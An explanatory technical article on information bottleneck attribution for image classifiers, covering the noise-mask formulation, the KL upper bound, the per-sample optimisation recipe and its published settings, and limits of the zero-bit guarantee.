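# Information bottleneck attribution for neural networks: fitting a mask per image or training a network to predict it

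## Attribution heatmaps and the information bottleneck

Information bottleneck attribution explains individual predictions of trained neural networks, initially image classifiers. It replaces parts of the signal inside the network with random noise and measures how many bits of information from each image region must remain for the prediction to hold. The result is a heatmap over the image. One can find the right amount of noise for each location by running a short optimisation for every new image, or by training a second network once, on a large dataset, to predict the amounts. The method's inventors recommend the optimisation. How good their reasons are depends on how one measures the quality of a heatmap, which is itself a hard problem.

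### Layers, channels and feature maps

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list ("locomotive", "monkey" and so on). It does this through a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional network, the usual type in this literature, the main layers consist of small filters. Each filter slides over the layer's input and produces a number at every position for how strongly the local patch matches the filter's pattern. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a channel. A layer with 256 filters has 256 channels of equal height and width. The stack of channels for one input image is the layer's feature map, R, and each number in it is a feature.

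The grids shrink in deeper layers because some layers move their filters two positions at a time and pooling layers keep only one value from each small block. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes of 56 × 56 positions in a shallow layer and 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 in a deep one. On the 7 × 7 grid, each position corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Shallow channels respond to edges and textures, while deep channels respond to patterns much closer to the classes.

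Deep feature maps keep the rough spatial layout of the image because each filter reads only a small neighbourhood. A value in the upper left of a deep feature map still depends mainly on the upper left of the image, though on a wider area of it than in a shallow layer. An attribution method can therefore score each position in a feature map and enlarge the grid of scores to cover the image. Enlarging the grid blurs the heatmap, especially for deeper layers. Shallow layers give finer heatmaps, but Domeniconi and colleagues warn that these are often noisy and less specific to the class. The choice of layer for any method that works on a feature map involves this trade-off.

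### What a heatmap means, and why nobody can check it directly

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes feature attribution as a way of distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the features of the input. An attribution heatmap shows this distribution by giving each region of the input a score for its importance to the model's output. The scores describe the model, but they are easy to misread as showing where the object is, because the important regions often coincide with the object.

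A heatmap that looks wrong to a person may still correctly show what the network uses. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a locomotive. If the heatmap highlights the tracks instead of the locomotive, the network may really recognise locomotives by their tracks, in which case the heatmap is right and the network has a flaw. Or the network may rely on the locomotive, and the heatmap is wrong. We can't tell which by inspecting the heatmap alone.

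Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the winning entry in PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition contest, which identified trains by the rails, boats by the water and horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse pictures. Organisers and participants had overlooked the watermark for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that the classifier relied on water for almost all the boat images in the dataset. A reader who judged the heatmaps for these images by whether they covered the boat would have rejected correct explanations.

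A heatmap can also mislead in the opposite way, by highlighting a feature that the classifier did not learn to use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of all pictures regardless of class, and in the third it was absent. The classifiers trained on the first version learned to exploit the watermark, and their area under the ROC curve (a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative. Yet five common attribution methods highlighted the watermark in the test images for all the classifiers, including those trained without it. Whether the test image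 had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the attribution score of the area where the watermark could appear, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

This also weakens the horse finding a little. Two of the five methods were variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind that finding, with the same parameters. A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence by itself that a classifier relies on it. Establishing that requires a separate test of the classifier, such as measuring the drop in accuracy, as Clark and colleagues did. Their experiment did not include information bottleneck attribution, so it does not show whether that method has the same weakness.

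Heatmaps for real photographs can't be compared with a correct answer, because there is none to compare them with. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that the correct explanation depends on what the model has learned, which nobody knows in advance. If a species of bird always appears in front of trees, the classifier may be using the trees, so an outline of the bird is not ground truth. To avoid this problem, they use artificial images with six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds, and the same distribution of backgrounds for every class. Since the background cannot help to predict the class, and their classifiers reach about 99% accuracy, they take the pixels of the shape as the correct answer. This is a reasonable assumption, but it can be made only for artificial data. For photographs, researchers use indirect measures, which can fail badly. One popular measure, Average Drop,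 gives its best possible score to a heatmap that marks every pixel as fully important.

Without a ground truth, disagreements between attribution methods tend to persist. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that the methods disagree because each one makes assumptions. Many methods, for instance, have to choose how to represent a feature's absence, and a black patch, a blurred patch and an average patch give different results. Information bottleneck attribution also makes such a choice, replacing the feature with noise that has the feature's usual mean and variance. In return, Schulz and colleagues hope to guarantee that if a region scores zero bits, the network does not need it for the prediction. Under that guarantee, the network would not need a locomotive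 that is dark in the heatmap.

### Measuring information in bits

Such a guarantee requires a way to measure information. The basic tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q. For every possible outcome z, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and then averages these logarithms with P's probabilities as weights:

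KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) · log₂( P(z) / Q(z) )

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Mutual information, I[X;Z], is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is an average of KL divergences. For each value of X, one compares the distribution of Z given that value with the overall distribution of Z, and then averages over the values of X:

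I[X;Z] = average over X of KL[ P(Z|X) ‖ P(Z) ]

If Z behaves in the same way whatever X is, every divergence is zero, and Z contains no information about X.

In a small example, X is one fact about an image region, "rails" or "no rails", each with probability ½, and Z is a signal that passes this fact on. An intact signal carries 1 bit. If a coin flip replaces the signal one time in five, Z is correct 90% of the time (80% from the intact signal and 10% from lucky flips). Given "rails", the distribution of Z is 0.9 to 0.1, while its overall distribution is 0.5 to 0.5, so the divergence is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232, or about 0.53 bits. "No rails" gives the same figure by symmetry, so the mutual information is also 0.53 bits, and noise in a fifth of the cases has removed almost half of the information. If coin flips replace the signal half of the time, 0.19 bits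 remain, and if they always replace it, no information remains.

### The information bottleneck objective

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines a good summary of a signal X as one that keeps what is relevant and drops the rest. Earlier theory left the user to specify what was relevant, through a function that penalises each kind of error. The paper instead names a second variable, Y, and counts as relevant whatever in X helps to predict Y. For example, a recording of speech contains orders of magnitude more information than a transcript of the words. Most of the recording can be dropped if Y is the transcript, but different parts must be kept if Y is the speaker's identity. The summary, Z, is the bottleneck through which all information about Y must pass.

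In the notation that attribution work uses, the objective is

max I[Y;Z] − β I[X;Z]

The first term is the information the summary holds about the label, and the second, which is subtracted, is β times the information it holds about the input. Suppose a picture contains only two independent one-bit facts, whether there is a train and whether it is day or night, and the label depends only on the train. A summary with both facts scores 1 − 2β, one with the train alone scores 1 − β, and an empty one scores 0. For any β between 0 and 1, the best summary keeps the train and drops the time of day. Above 1, the best summary is empty because the other two score below 0. At β = 0, keeping the time of day does not lower the score.

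β is easy to misread when comparing the original paper with later ones, because its placement changes. Tishby and colleagues minimise I[X;Z] − β I[Y;Z], so a large β means a detailed summary. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) notes that later work moves β to the other term. In information bottleneck attribution, a large β means strong compression.

For a long time the objective was of little use for neural networks, because mutual information is hard to compute. The overall distribution P(Z) requires a sum or an integral over every possible input. This is feasible when all variables are discrete or all are jointly Gaussian, and photographs are neither. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the two intractable distributions with tractable stand-ins:

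- For the probability of the label given Z, they substitute the output of a second network that reads Z. This gives a lower bound on I[Y;Z], and maximising it amounts to minimising the ordinary classification loss.
- For P(Z), they substitute a fixed, simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. This gives an upper bound on I[X;Z], since the average divergence is smallest when the reference is the true P(Z), and any other reference makes it larger. In the rails example, a reference of 0.6 to 0.4 would raise the figure from 0.53 to 0.56 bits.

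They also write Z as a fixed function of the input and a separate random number, so that ordinary gradient-based training works despite the randomness. The resulting loss can be computed on high-dimensional data such as images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network made 1.13% errors, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck, and it did best when the upper bound was about 10 to 100 bits per image. The error rate rose sharply when a higher β pushed the information below log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, the amount needed to tell ten digits apart.

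### Trained-in and post hoc bottlenecks

Alemi and colleagues trained the bottleneck and the classifier together, and others have also changed how a classifier is trained to make it easier to interpret. *InfoMask* (Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues, 2019) builds a masking bottleneck into a chest X-ray classifier so that it can localise pneumonia after training on image-level labels alone. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) adds penalties during training that shape where in the image a classifier's evidence lies. A post hoc bottleneck goes into a finished classifier whose weights stay frozen, and only the amount of noise varies. Training with a bottleneck produces a new classifier, which may rely on different evidence than the old one did, and the heatmap explains the new classifier. Somebody who wants to know why a classifier already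 in use in a hospital gave a certain answer therefore needs a post hoc bottleneck.

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt, Tombari and Landgraf, ICLR 2020) turned the information bottleneck into a post hoc attribution method. The bottleneck sits after one layer of the frozen classifier and mixes the feature map with noise. A mask, λ, with values between 0 and 1, controls how much of each feature passes. The per-sample bottleneck optimises this mask afresh for every image, while the readout bottleneck trains a second network on a whole dataset to predict it from the classifier's feature maps. Schulz and colleagues tested both on the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 against ten other attribution methods, and they generally recommend the per-sample bottleneck.

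## How the noise layer measures the information in a region

The per-sample bottleneck and the readout bottleneck use the same noise layer and count bits in the same way. They differ only in how they obtain the mask, so any weakness in the bit scores affects both and gives no reason to prefer either.

### Replacing features with noise

The noise layer takes the feature map R and passes on the bottleneck output

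Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, with ε drawn from N(μ_R, σ_R²)

In the formula, each feature has its own λ between 0 and 1 and its own noise value ε, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with that feature's usual mean μ_R and variance σ_R². At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. If a feature has the value 3, its usual mean is 1, and λ is 0.5, the output varies randomly around 2.

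Schulz and colleagues damp the signal as the noise increases, so that noise replaces signal. They do this because the layers after the bottleneck are frozen and learned their weights on feature values with a certain spread, which adding noise to the full-strength signal would widen. Damping also makes it possible to remove a feature completely. With added noise alone, some trace of the signal would remain however strong the noise.

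The damping only approximately preserves the usual spread. Schulz and colleagues concede that Z does not in general have the same mean and variance as R, because the mask and the feature map both depend on the image and may correlate. The variance shrinks even without such a correlation. If λ is the same for every image, the variance of Z is [λ² + (1 − λ)²]σ_R², which equals σ_R² only at λ = 0 and λ = 1. In between, the later layers receive features that vary less than usual, with half the original variance at λ = 0.5.

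Each feature (one channel at one position) has its own μ_R and σ_R, estimated from data, so the noise at that position resembles what the channel usually produces there. The usage example for IBA, the software library that Schulz and colleagues published with the method, estimates them for VGG-16 from 5,000 ImageNet photographs. According to the library's documentation, 10,000 independent samples are usually enough. The library can stop the classifier at the bottleneck layer, and it updates a running mean and standard deviation with each batch of images, so it does not have to store the feature maps. It also sets a minimum of 0.01 for the standard deviation. Otherwise, a feature that hardly ever changes would have a standard deviation close to zero, and even a tiny deviation from its mean would count as extreme.

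### Deriving the upper bound

The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the feature map and the bottleneck output:

I[R;Z] = average over R of KL[ P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z) ]

The first distribution, P(Z|R), is easy to compute. Once the feature map and the mask are fixed, only the noise is random, so each feature of Z is Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ_R and variance (1 − λ)²σ_R². The second, the overall distribution P(Z), is intractable here too, so Schulz and colleagues replace it with Q(Z) = N(μ_R, σ_R²), a fixed distribution in which all features are independent. Q(Z) is the distribution of the noise itself, so it describes the output of a bottleneck that lets nothing from the feature map through.

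The derivation follows Alemi and colleagues and takes three steps.

1. Write the mutual information as a single average over images and noise: I[R;Z] = E[ log( P(Z|R) / P(Z) ) ].
2. Multiply and divide by Q(Z) inside the logarithm, which changes nothing, and split the result: I[R;Z] = E[ log( P(Z|R) / Q(Z) ) ] + E[ log( Q(Z) / P(Z) ) ].
3. Recognise both terms as KL divergences. The first is the average over R of KL[ P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ], which is the information loss L_I. The second no longer contains R, so only the overall distribution of Z matters, and the term equals −KL[ P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) ].

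Together, these steps give

I[R;Z] = L_I − KL[ P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) ] ≤ L_I

because a KL divergence is never negative. The size of the overestimate is exactly the divergence between the true distribution of the bottleneck output and its Gaussian stand-in.

L_I is still an upper bound when the features are neither Gaussian nor independent, but a looser one. Schulz and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by noting that activations after convolutional and linear layers tend to have that shape. They acknowledge that independence generally does not hold, but argue that this can only lead to an overestimate.

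### The bits in a single feature

Both distributions in L_I are Gaussian, so no sampling is necessary to compute the divergence. It is simplest to write it for a standardised feature, r = (R − μ_R)/σ_R, which counts how many standard deviations a feature lies from its usual mean. Given r, the standardised output has mean λr and variance (1 − λ)², while the reference has mean 0 and variance 1. The general formula for two Gaussians, which Zhang, Li and colleagues apply to a related bottleneck in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), then becomes

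KL = −ln(1 − λ) + [ (1 − λ)² + λ²r² ]/2 − 1/2

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts it to bits. For λ = 0.5 and r = 2, the result is 0.693 + (0.25 + 1)/2 − 0.5 = 0.818 nats, or about 1.18 bits. For λ = 0.5 and r = 0, it is 0.693 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.318 nats, or about 0.46 bits. For λ = 0, it is 0 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for any r.

| Bits per feature | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
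|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| λ = 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 4.94 |

When λ is above 0, even a feature exactly at its mean has a score above 0 bits, because the output varies less than pure noise would and so provides evidence that the feature is close to average. The score also grows with r², so under the same mask an unusually strong or weak activation scores more than an ordinary one. A heatmap of bits therefore depends on the activations as well as the mask. As λ approaches 1, the score grows without limit, because a real number passed through without noise can hold unlimited detail.

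We can also use the formula to check how loose the bound is in simple cases. Suppose a single feature really is Gaussian and λ is 0.5 for every image. The average of r² is then 1, so L_I is 0.64 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.50 bits. The difference arises entirely because the variance of Z is smaller than that of the reference.

Dependence between features has a much larger effect. If two channels are exact copies, each with its own noise, L_I doubles to 1.28 bits, but the true information rises only to 0.79 bits because the second copy mostly repeats the first. With 100 copies, L_I is 64 bits and the true figure is 3.3 bits. Real channels are not exact copies, but neighbouring features are computed from overlapping parts of the image. In *Why did my Neural Network do that?*, a review of the method on his blog, Elflein criticises the independence assumption for this reason.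 He warns that a poor approximation could assign bits to regions that are irrelevant to the decision, so high scores should be interpreted with care.

This weakens one of the advantages that Schulz and colleagues claim for the method, which is that scores in bits give an absolute frame of reference for comparing models, inputs and regions. The size of the overestimate depends on how strongly the features in a layer duplicate each other, and this may differ between classifiers. Three bits in VGG-16 may therefore not represent the same amount of information as three bits in ResNet-50.

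The reference distribution is also a choice. For models that match images with text, *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) uses a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 for every feature, in the same kind of bound. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) uses the same reference in vision transformers, networks in which patches of an image exchange information, but its bottlenecks learn their own internal variables and can adapt them to that reference. A trained classifier's features are fixed, so a mismatch with the reference loosens the bound. For example, if a feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and both the noise and the reference are standard Gaussians, L_I at λ = 0.5 is 2.26 bits instead of 0.64. The true information is still 0.50 bits, because a constant offset carries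 no information about the image. Estimating μ_R and σ_R avoids this extra looseness.

### The full objective

The mask should let through as little information as possible while the classifier still recognises the image. Schulz and colleagues minimise

L = L_CE + βL_I

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. For one image, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class when it receives Z instead of R.

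L_I is a sum over all features and is usually several orders of magnitude larger than L_CE, so Schulz and colleagues state β relative to k, the number of features. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the layer conv4_1 of VGG-16 has 512 channels of 28 × 28 positions, so k is 401,408 and β = 10/k is about 0.000025. With this β, the penalty βL_I is ten times the average information per feature. Lowering that average by 0.1 nats therefore offsets a rise of 1 nat in the classification loss, which occurs when the target probability falls by a factor of about 2.7.

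As in the work of Alemi and colleagues, minimising L_CE raises a lower bound on I[Y;Z], the information that Z holds about the label. Zhang and colleagues try to prove a stronger claim for a mask fitted to one image, that the mask with the lowest cross-entropy also maximises I[Y;Z] itself. Their proof considers slightly altered copies of the image and assumes that they all have the same label. But a label that never varies has no uncertainty to reduce, so I[Y;Z] is zero for every mask. Every mask is then a maximiser, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the one with the lowest cross-entropy. For a single image, it is safer to treat L_CE as a requirement that the classifier still gives the target class a high probability.

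### From features to a heatmap

Once the mask is set, every feature has a score in bits. To turn these scores into a heatmap, Schulz and colleagues add up the scores of all channels at each position:

m[h,w] = sum over channels c of KL[ P(Z[c,h,w] | R[c,h,w]) ‖ Q(Z[c,h,w]) ]

For conv4_1, summing over channels reduces 401,408 scores to a 28 × 28 grid. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest ones, then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The sum shows where information passes but no longer through which channels, so a bright region's score could come from a texture, a colour or the shape of an ear.

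In Schulz and colleagues' example for VGG-16, a photograph of monkeys in a tree, the faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree scores close to zero. Each position of a 28 × 28 grid covers 8 × 8 pixels. If the map comes from conv4_1, the layer they use for VGG-16, 3 bits per pixel is about 192 bits per position, or 0.375 bits for each of the 512 features. This is less than the 0.46 bits that even a feature whose value equals its mean scores at λ = 0.5. So at the brightest points of the heatmap, the mask still replaces, on average, more than half of each feature with noise.

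### How much a score of zero guarantees

The reasoning behind the guarantee for zero-bit regions is sound at the level of features. If λ is 0 for every channel in a region, the next layer receives noise there whose values do not depend on the region's features. If the classifier still gives the right answer, it does so without using those features.

The second condition matters as much as the first. Schulz and colleagues report that for β ≥ 1000/k the bottleneck discards all information and the probability of the correct class falls to 0. The heatmap is then uniformly dark, even though the network clearly needs some of the image. They state the guarantee without this condition, but the condition follows from their result. A dark region can be interpreted only alongside the classifier's output with the mask applied, which they print beside the heatmaps when comparing values of β.

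Even when the prediction does not change, the network may still use information from a zero-bit region when there is no noise, as Schulz and colleagues concede. Suppose the classifier can recognise a locomotive from either its body or the tracks, and normally uses both. Keeping both takes more bits than keeping one, so the objective favours a mask that drops one of them. If it drops the body, the locomotive is dark in the heatmap, but this shows only that the tracks were enough. A different mask might have dropped the tracks. The guarantee therefore only partly resolves the doubt about a heatmap that highlights the tracks, because it shows that the network can do without the locomotive but not that it ignores the locomotive in the original photograph.

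Elflein writes that features with zero estimated information certainly have no influence on the network's predictions, which is a stronger claim than Schulz and colleagues make. The claim could fail in a case that Schulz and colleagues mention, where a picture shows several objects of the same class. Each object provides evidence for the class, and the per-sample bottleneck may discard some of it.

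Practical heatmaps also contain no exact zeros, because the function that produces λ approaches 0 without reaching it. Dark regions therefore score close to zero, and the paper's abstract extends the guarantee to them. But small scores can add up. A quarter of a 224 × 224 image has 12,544 pixels, and at 0.01 bits per pixel they hold up to 125 bits, while naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only about 10. The true information may be much lower than 125 bits, because L_I overestimates it, but one cannot tell from the heatmap by how much. A remedy that takes little compute is to set λ to exactly 0 throughout the dark region, run the classifier again with several draws of noise, and see whether the prediction holds.

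L_I is an upper bound on mutual information, which is an average over many images. A heatmap shows the scores for a single image, where the bound can fail, a limitation that Schulz and colleagues do not discuss. In the earlier example of a single Gaussian feature with λ = 0.5 for all images, the score at r = 2 is 1.18 bits, but the divergence from the true distribution P(Z) is 1.58 bits. At r = 0, the score is too high, at 0.46 bits against a true 0.14. The overestimates for ordinary values outweigh the underestimates for unusual ones, so the average is still an upper bound. But the unusual activations, whose scores can be too low, may well be the ones that identify the object. A feature with λ = 0 does not have this problem, because the argument about pure noise holds for each image separately and does not need the bound.

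Finally, the guarantee applies to features, but people read heatmaps as describing pixels. Each feature depends on a window of the image, its receptive field. In VGG-16, the filters and pooling layers up to conv4_1 give each feature there a window of 60 × 60 pixels, although the heatmap displays its score over roughly 8 × 8. A pixel in a dark position next to a bright one lies inside the windows of the bright features and can still affect the prediction through them. Only pixels more than about 30 pixels from every bright position cannot affect the prediction this way. Enlarging the heatmap adds a smaller error, because interpolation blends the scores of neighbouring bright and dark positions.

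Zhang and colleagues object that the enlargement only approximates the information in the input and makes sense only for convolutional networks. On their project page, *InputIBA*, they call the resulting maps blurry and inaccurate. These points suggest that the zero-bit guarantee weakens near the edges of bright regions.

### Choosing the layer

An earlier layer would reduce this last problem. Late layers blur the map because their grids are coarse and each feature covers a wide window. In conv1_1, the first layer of VGG-16, each feature depends on only 3 × 3 pixels and the grid is as fine as the image, so the map needs no enlarging. But the finest map is not always the best, so the bottleneck does not necessarily belong at the start of the network.

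The obstacle is the Gaussian reference. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is a reasonable approximation in deep layers but overestimates the information more and more towards the input. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels in images are often nearly the same, and so are neighbouring features in the first layers. These features are therefore closer to the example of the identical channels, where L_I was 64 bits instead of 3.3. An inflated L_I distorts the scale and also affects the optimisation. L_I enters the objective with the weight β, so every kept feature is penalised too heavily and the optimisation adds more noise.

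Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a broom next to a trashcan. They apply the method of Schulz and colleagues to VGG-16 and move the bottleneck step by step from conv4_1 to conv1_1. The method assigns some of the information to the trashcan and the surroundings, which are irrelevant. As the bottleneck moves towards the input, the scores spread more evenly over the image and the broom's scores fall, until the broom disappears from the map at conv1_1. A user who trusted this heatmap would conclude that the classifier does not particularly rely on the broom.

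The example shows that the choice of layer can change the explanation of the same prediction. It is weaker evidence that the overestimate causes the change, because it covers only one image and does not measure the overestimate at each layer. The layers also differ in other ways. The first layer has 64 channels of 224 × 224 positions, or about 3.2 million features, eight times as many as conv4_1, and each responds to a tiny patch that hardly matters for the class by itself. Even with a perfect measure of information, it might be harder to single out the broom among them with an optimisation of the same length. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fading to the overestimate, and their own method, InputIBA, avoids the Gaussian reference at the input by starting from a mask in a deep layer.

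Because both ends of the network have drawbacks, Schulz and colleagues place the per-sample bottleneck in the middle, after conv4_1 in VGG-16 and after the last conv3 block in ResNet-50. Both layers have a grid of 28 × 28 positions, so every heatmap from them is built from 784 scores, even if it looks smooth when enlarged to the size of the image.

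## The per-sample bottleneck: fitting a mask to one image

With the bottleneck after conv4_1 of VGG-16, the mask for one image has 401,408 values of λ. The per-sample bottleneck finds these values by gradient descent. It starts from the same mask for every image, and the only information it keeps from earlier images is the estimated mean and standard deviation of each feature.

### The algorithm

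Schulz and colleagues produce a heatmap in five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the feature map R at the chosen layer.
2. Give every feature a parameter α = 5 and set λ = blur(sigmoid(α)). The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−α), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the blur averages neighbouring positions. Every λ is then about 0.993.
3. Copy the image 10 times and mix each copy's feature map with different random noise, using the same mask for all copies.
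4. Run the copies through the remaining layers, compute L_CE + βL_I, and adjust every α by one step of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, with a learning rate of 1. Repeat with fresh noise until the mask has had 10 steps.
5. Compute the KL divergence of each feature under the final mask, add up the channels at each position, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

λ must stay between 0 and 1, so the method optimizes α, which can take any value, and applies a sigmoid to get λ. A gradient step applied directly to λ could overshoot these limits and would need clipping.

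Schulz and colleagues start with almost no noise because they want to retain all the information at first and then let the mask suppress unimportant regions. At λ = 0.993, the next layer receives 99.3% of each feature's value plus 0.7% noise, so the classifier works almost as usual and the gradient shows which features its output depends on. Starting from pure noise would be harder because the output would hardly depend on the image, and the gradient would give little indication of which features to restore.

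Starting at α = 5 makes the gradient of the classification loss small, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there, with a slope of 0.0066 compared with 0.25 at α = 0. Adam compensates by dividing each gradient by a running estimate of its size. If a gradient keeps pointing in the same direction, α moves by about the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient is. With a learning rate of 1, the α of an irrelevant feature can fall from 5 to 0 in five steps and to about −5 in ten, which takes λ from 0.993 to 0.5 and then to 0.007. With a learning rate of 0.1, λ would still be above 0.98 after ten steps. The IBA documentation also gives the small number of steps as the reason for the high learning rate.

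L_CE depends on the noise, so its gradient varies from one noise draw to the next. A single draw may happen to obscure an important feature or resemble a pattern that the classifier responds to. Averaging over the ten copies, each with an independent draw, makes the random error in the gradient about 3.2 times smaller (the square root of 10).

Each heatmap takes 100 noisy passes through the classifier, ten copies at each of ten steps, and each pass needs a gradient. Because the classifier's weights stay frozen, the gradient only has to be computed back to the bottleneck. Schulz and colleagues consider the amount of computation comparable to that of SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image. A trained readout network needs no gradients for a new image.

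Later work has kept this recipe with some changes. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, use five copies and ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.01 to explain models that match images with text. They see no significant difference in performance with other learning rates or more steps. This is weak evidence that the learning rate hardly matters for the original method, because ten Adam steps of 0.01 move α by only about 0.1. If their masks also start at α = 5, every λ stays above 0.99. Small differences between features can still produce a ranking of regions, but a mask that lets nearly everything through does not test whether the model can do without any of them.

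### Grid artefacts and blurring

Without the blur, the optimisation overfits to a grid. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to pooling layers and to convolutional layers whose filters skip positions, which don't use parts of their input. If a filter covers a single position and moves two positions at a time, it uses only a quarter of all positions. Noise at the others lowers L_I and leaves L_CE unchanged, so the mask closes there and stays open at the positions the filter uses. Max pooling has a similar but less regular effect because it passes on only the highest value in each block.

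"Restricting the Flow" shows that without smoothing, the mask at conv1_3, an early layer of ResNet-50, develops a grid during optimisation. Smoothing prevents the grid and also makes the mask less likely to overfit to small areas.

The grid is in a sense correct, since later layers do skip those positions, but it has little to do with the content of the picture. If the photograph were shifted slightly, different parts of the object would fall on the positions that the classifier uses. The gaps therefore don't show whether a feature such as a monkey's face mattered.

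Blurring the finished heatmap would hide the grid, but it would have a different effect from blurring the mask during the optimisation. Suppose that the next layer uses position A and skips its neighbour B, that the classifier needs λ = 0.8 at A, and that the blur replaces both values with their average. Without a blur during the optimisation, λ ends at 0.8 for A and near 0 for B. Averaging them afterwards gives about 0.4 at each position. The classifier has never run with this averaged mask, which may let too little information through at A. If the blur is part of the mask, λ can reach 0.8 at A only if the sigmoid values at A and B average 0.8. The gradient then acts on both positions, as Schulz and colleagues point out, and the information at B counts towards L_I. The heatmap is also based on the same smooth mask that the classifier ran with.

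Blurring the mask loses some detail. The blur is a Gaussian filter whose width, σ_s, is 1 position in the published settings, which gives the central position a weight of only about 0.16. If all of a feature's neighbours are closed, its λ therefore cannot rise above about 0.16. To let a feature through almost intact, the mask has to open a whole neighbourhood of the 28 × 28 grid.

### The published settings

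Schulz and colleagues use the same settings for both classifiers except for the layer, which is conv3_4 in ResNet-50 and conv4_1 in VGG-16.

| Setting | Chosen value | Values in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 |
| β | 10/k | 0.001/k, 0.01/k, 0.1/k, 1/k, 10/k, 100/k, 300/k |
| Steps | 10 | 1, 3, 5, 10, 30, 100 |
| Copies | 10 | 1, 5, 10, 30 |
| Blur width σ_s | 1 | 0.5, 1, 2 |

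They chose these values by grid search, trying combinations of the listed values and keeping the one with the best degradation score. To compute this score, one replaces tiles of the image with a constant value in the order given by the heatmap and records the classifier's confidence. The score is the area between the curve for removing the least relevant tiles first and the curve for removing the most relevant first. The per-sample bottleneck was therefore tuned on one of the measures used in the later comparison, while the competing methods use the settings their inventors suggested.

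The search did not include the choice of layer. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, fit a mask at each of three depths of a chest X-ray classifier instead of choosing a single layer. They use a threshold to turn each heatmap into a yes-or-no map and keep only the regions marked in all three. On the NIH ChestX-ray8 dataset, this raised the average intersection over union (IoU) with the boxes that experts had drawn around the disease from 0.114 to 0.189. IoU is the shared area divided by the combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. The procedure takes three optimisations per image, and the combined map no longer measures information in bits.

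### What happens as β rises

Schulz and colleagues use one photograph and ResNet-50 to show the effect of β. The heatmap at β = 0.1/k looks similar to the one at 1/k, but the mask adds less noise and lets more information through. As β increases, less information passes, the bright area narrows to the most relevant regions, and the probability of the correct class falls. At β = 1000/k, no information passes.

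The mask collapses because keeping information would add more to the penalty than it could remove from the classification loss. Suppose that with pure noise in the layer, the classifier gives the target class a probability of 1 in 1,000, so that L_CE is 6.9 nats. A mask can then lower the classification loss by at most 6.9 nats. The penalty βL_I equals βk times the average information loss per feature, so keeping any information can lower the total loss only if that average is below 6.9/(βk). The table compares this limit with the averages that Schulz and colleagues report for ResNet-50.

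| β | Reported average information loss per feature | Limit above which pure noise is better (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 69 |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 6.9 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 0.69 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| 1000/k | not reported | 0.0069 |

At β = 1000/k, a mask could let through at most 0.0069 nats per feature. The masks at β = 100/k let through more than that on average, and they already discard evidence that the classifier needs. So probably no mask can stay within the limit at 1000/k and still keep enough evidence for the prediction.

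The reported averages can be compared with one another, but their scale is uncertain. Schulz and colleagues list an average of 2.5 for the starting mask, while the formula for a single feature gives at least 4.5 nats at λ = 0.993, whatever the feature's value. This discrepancy is too small to affect the argument about 1000/k.

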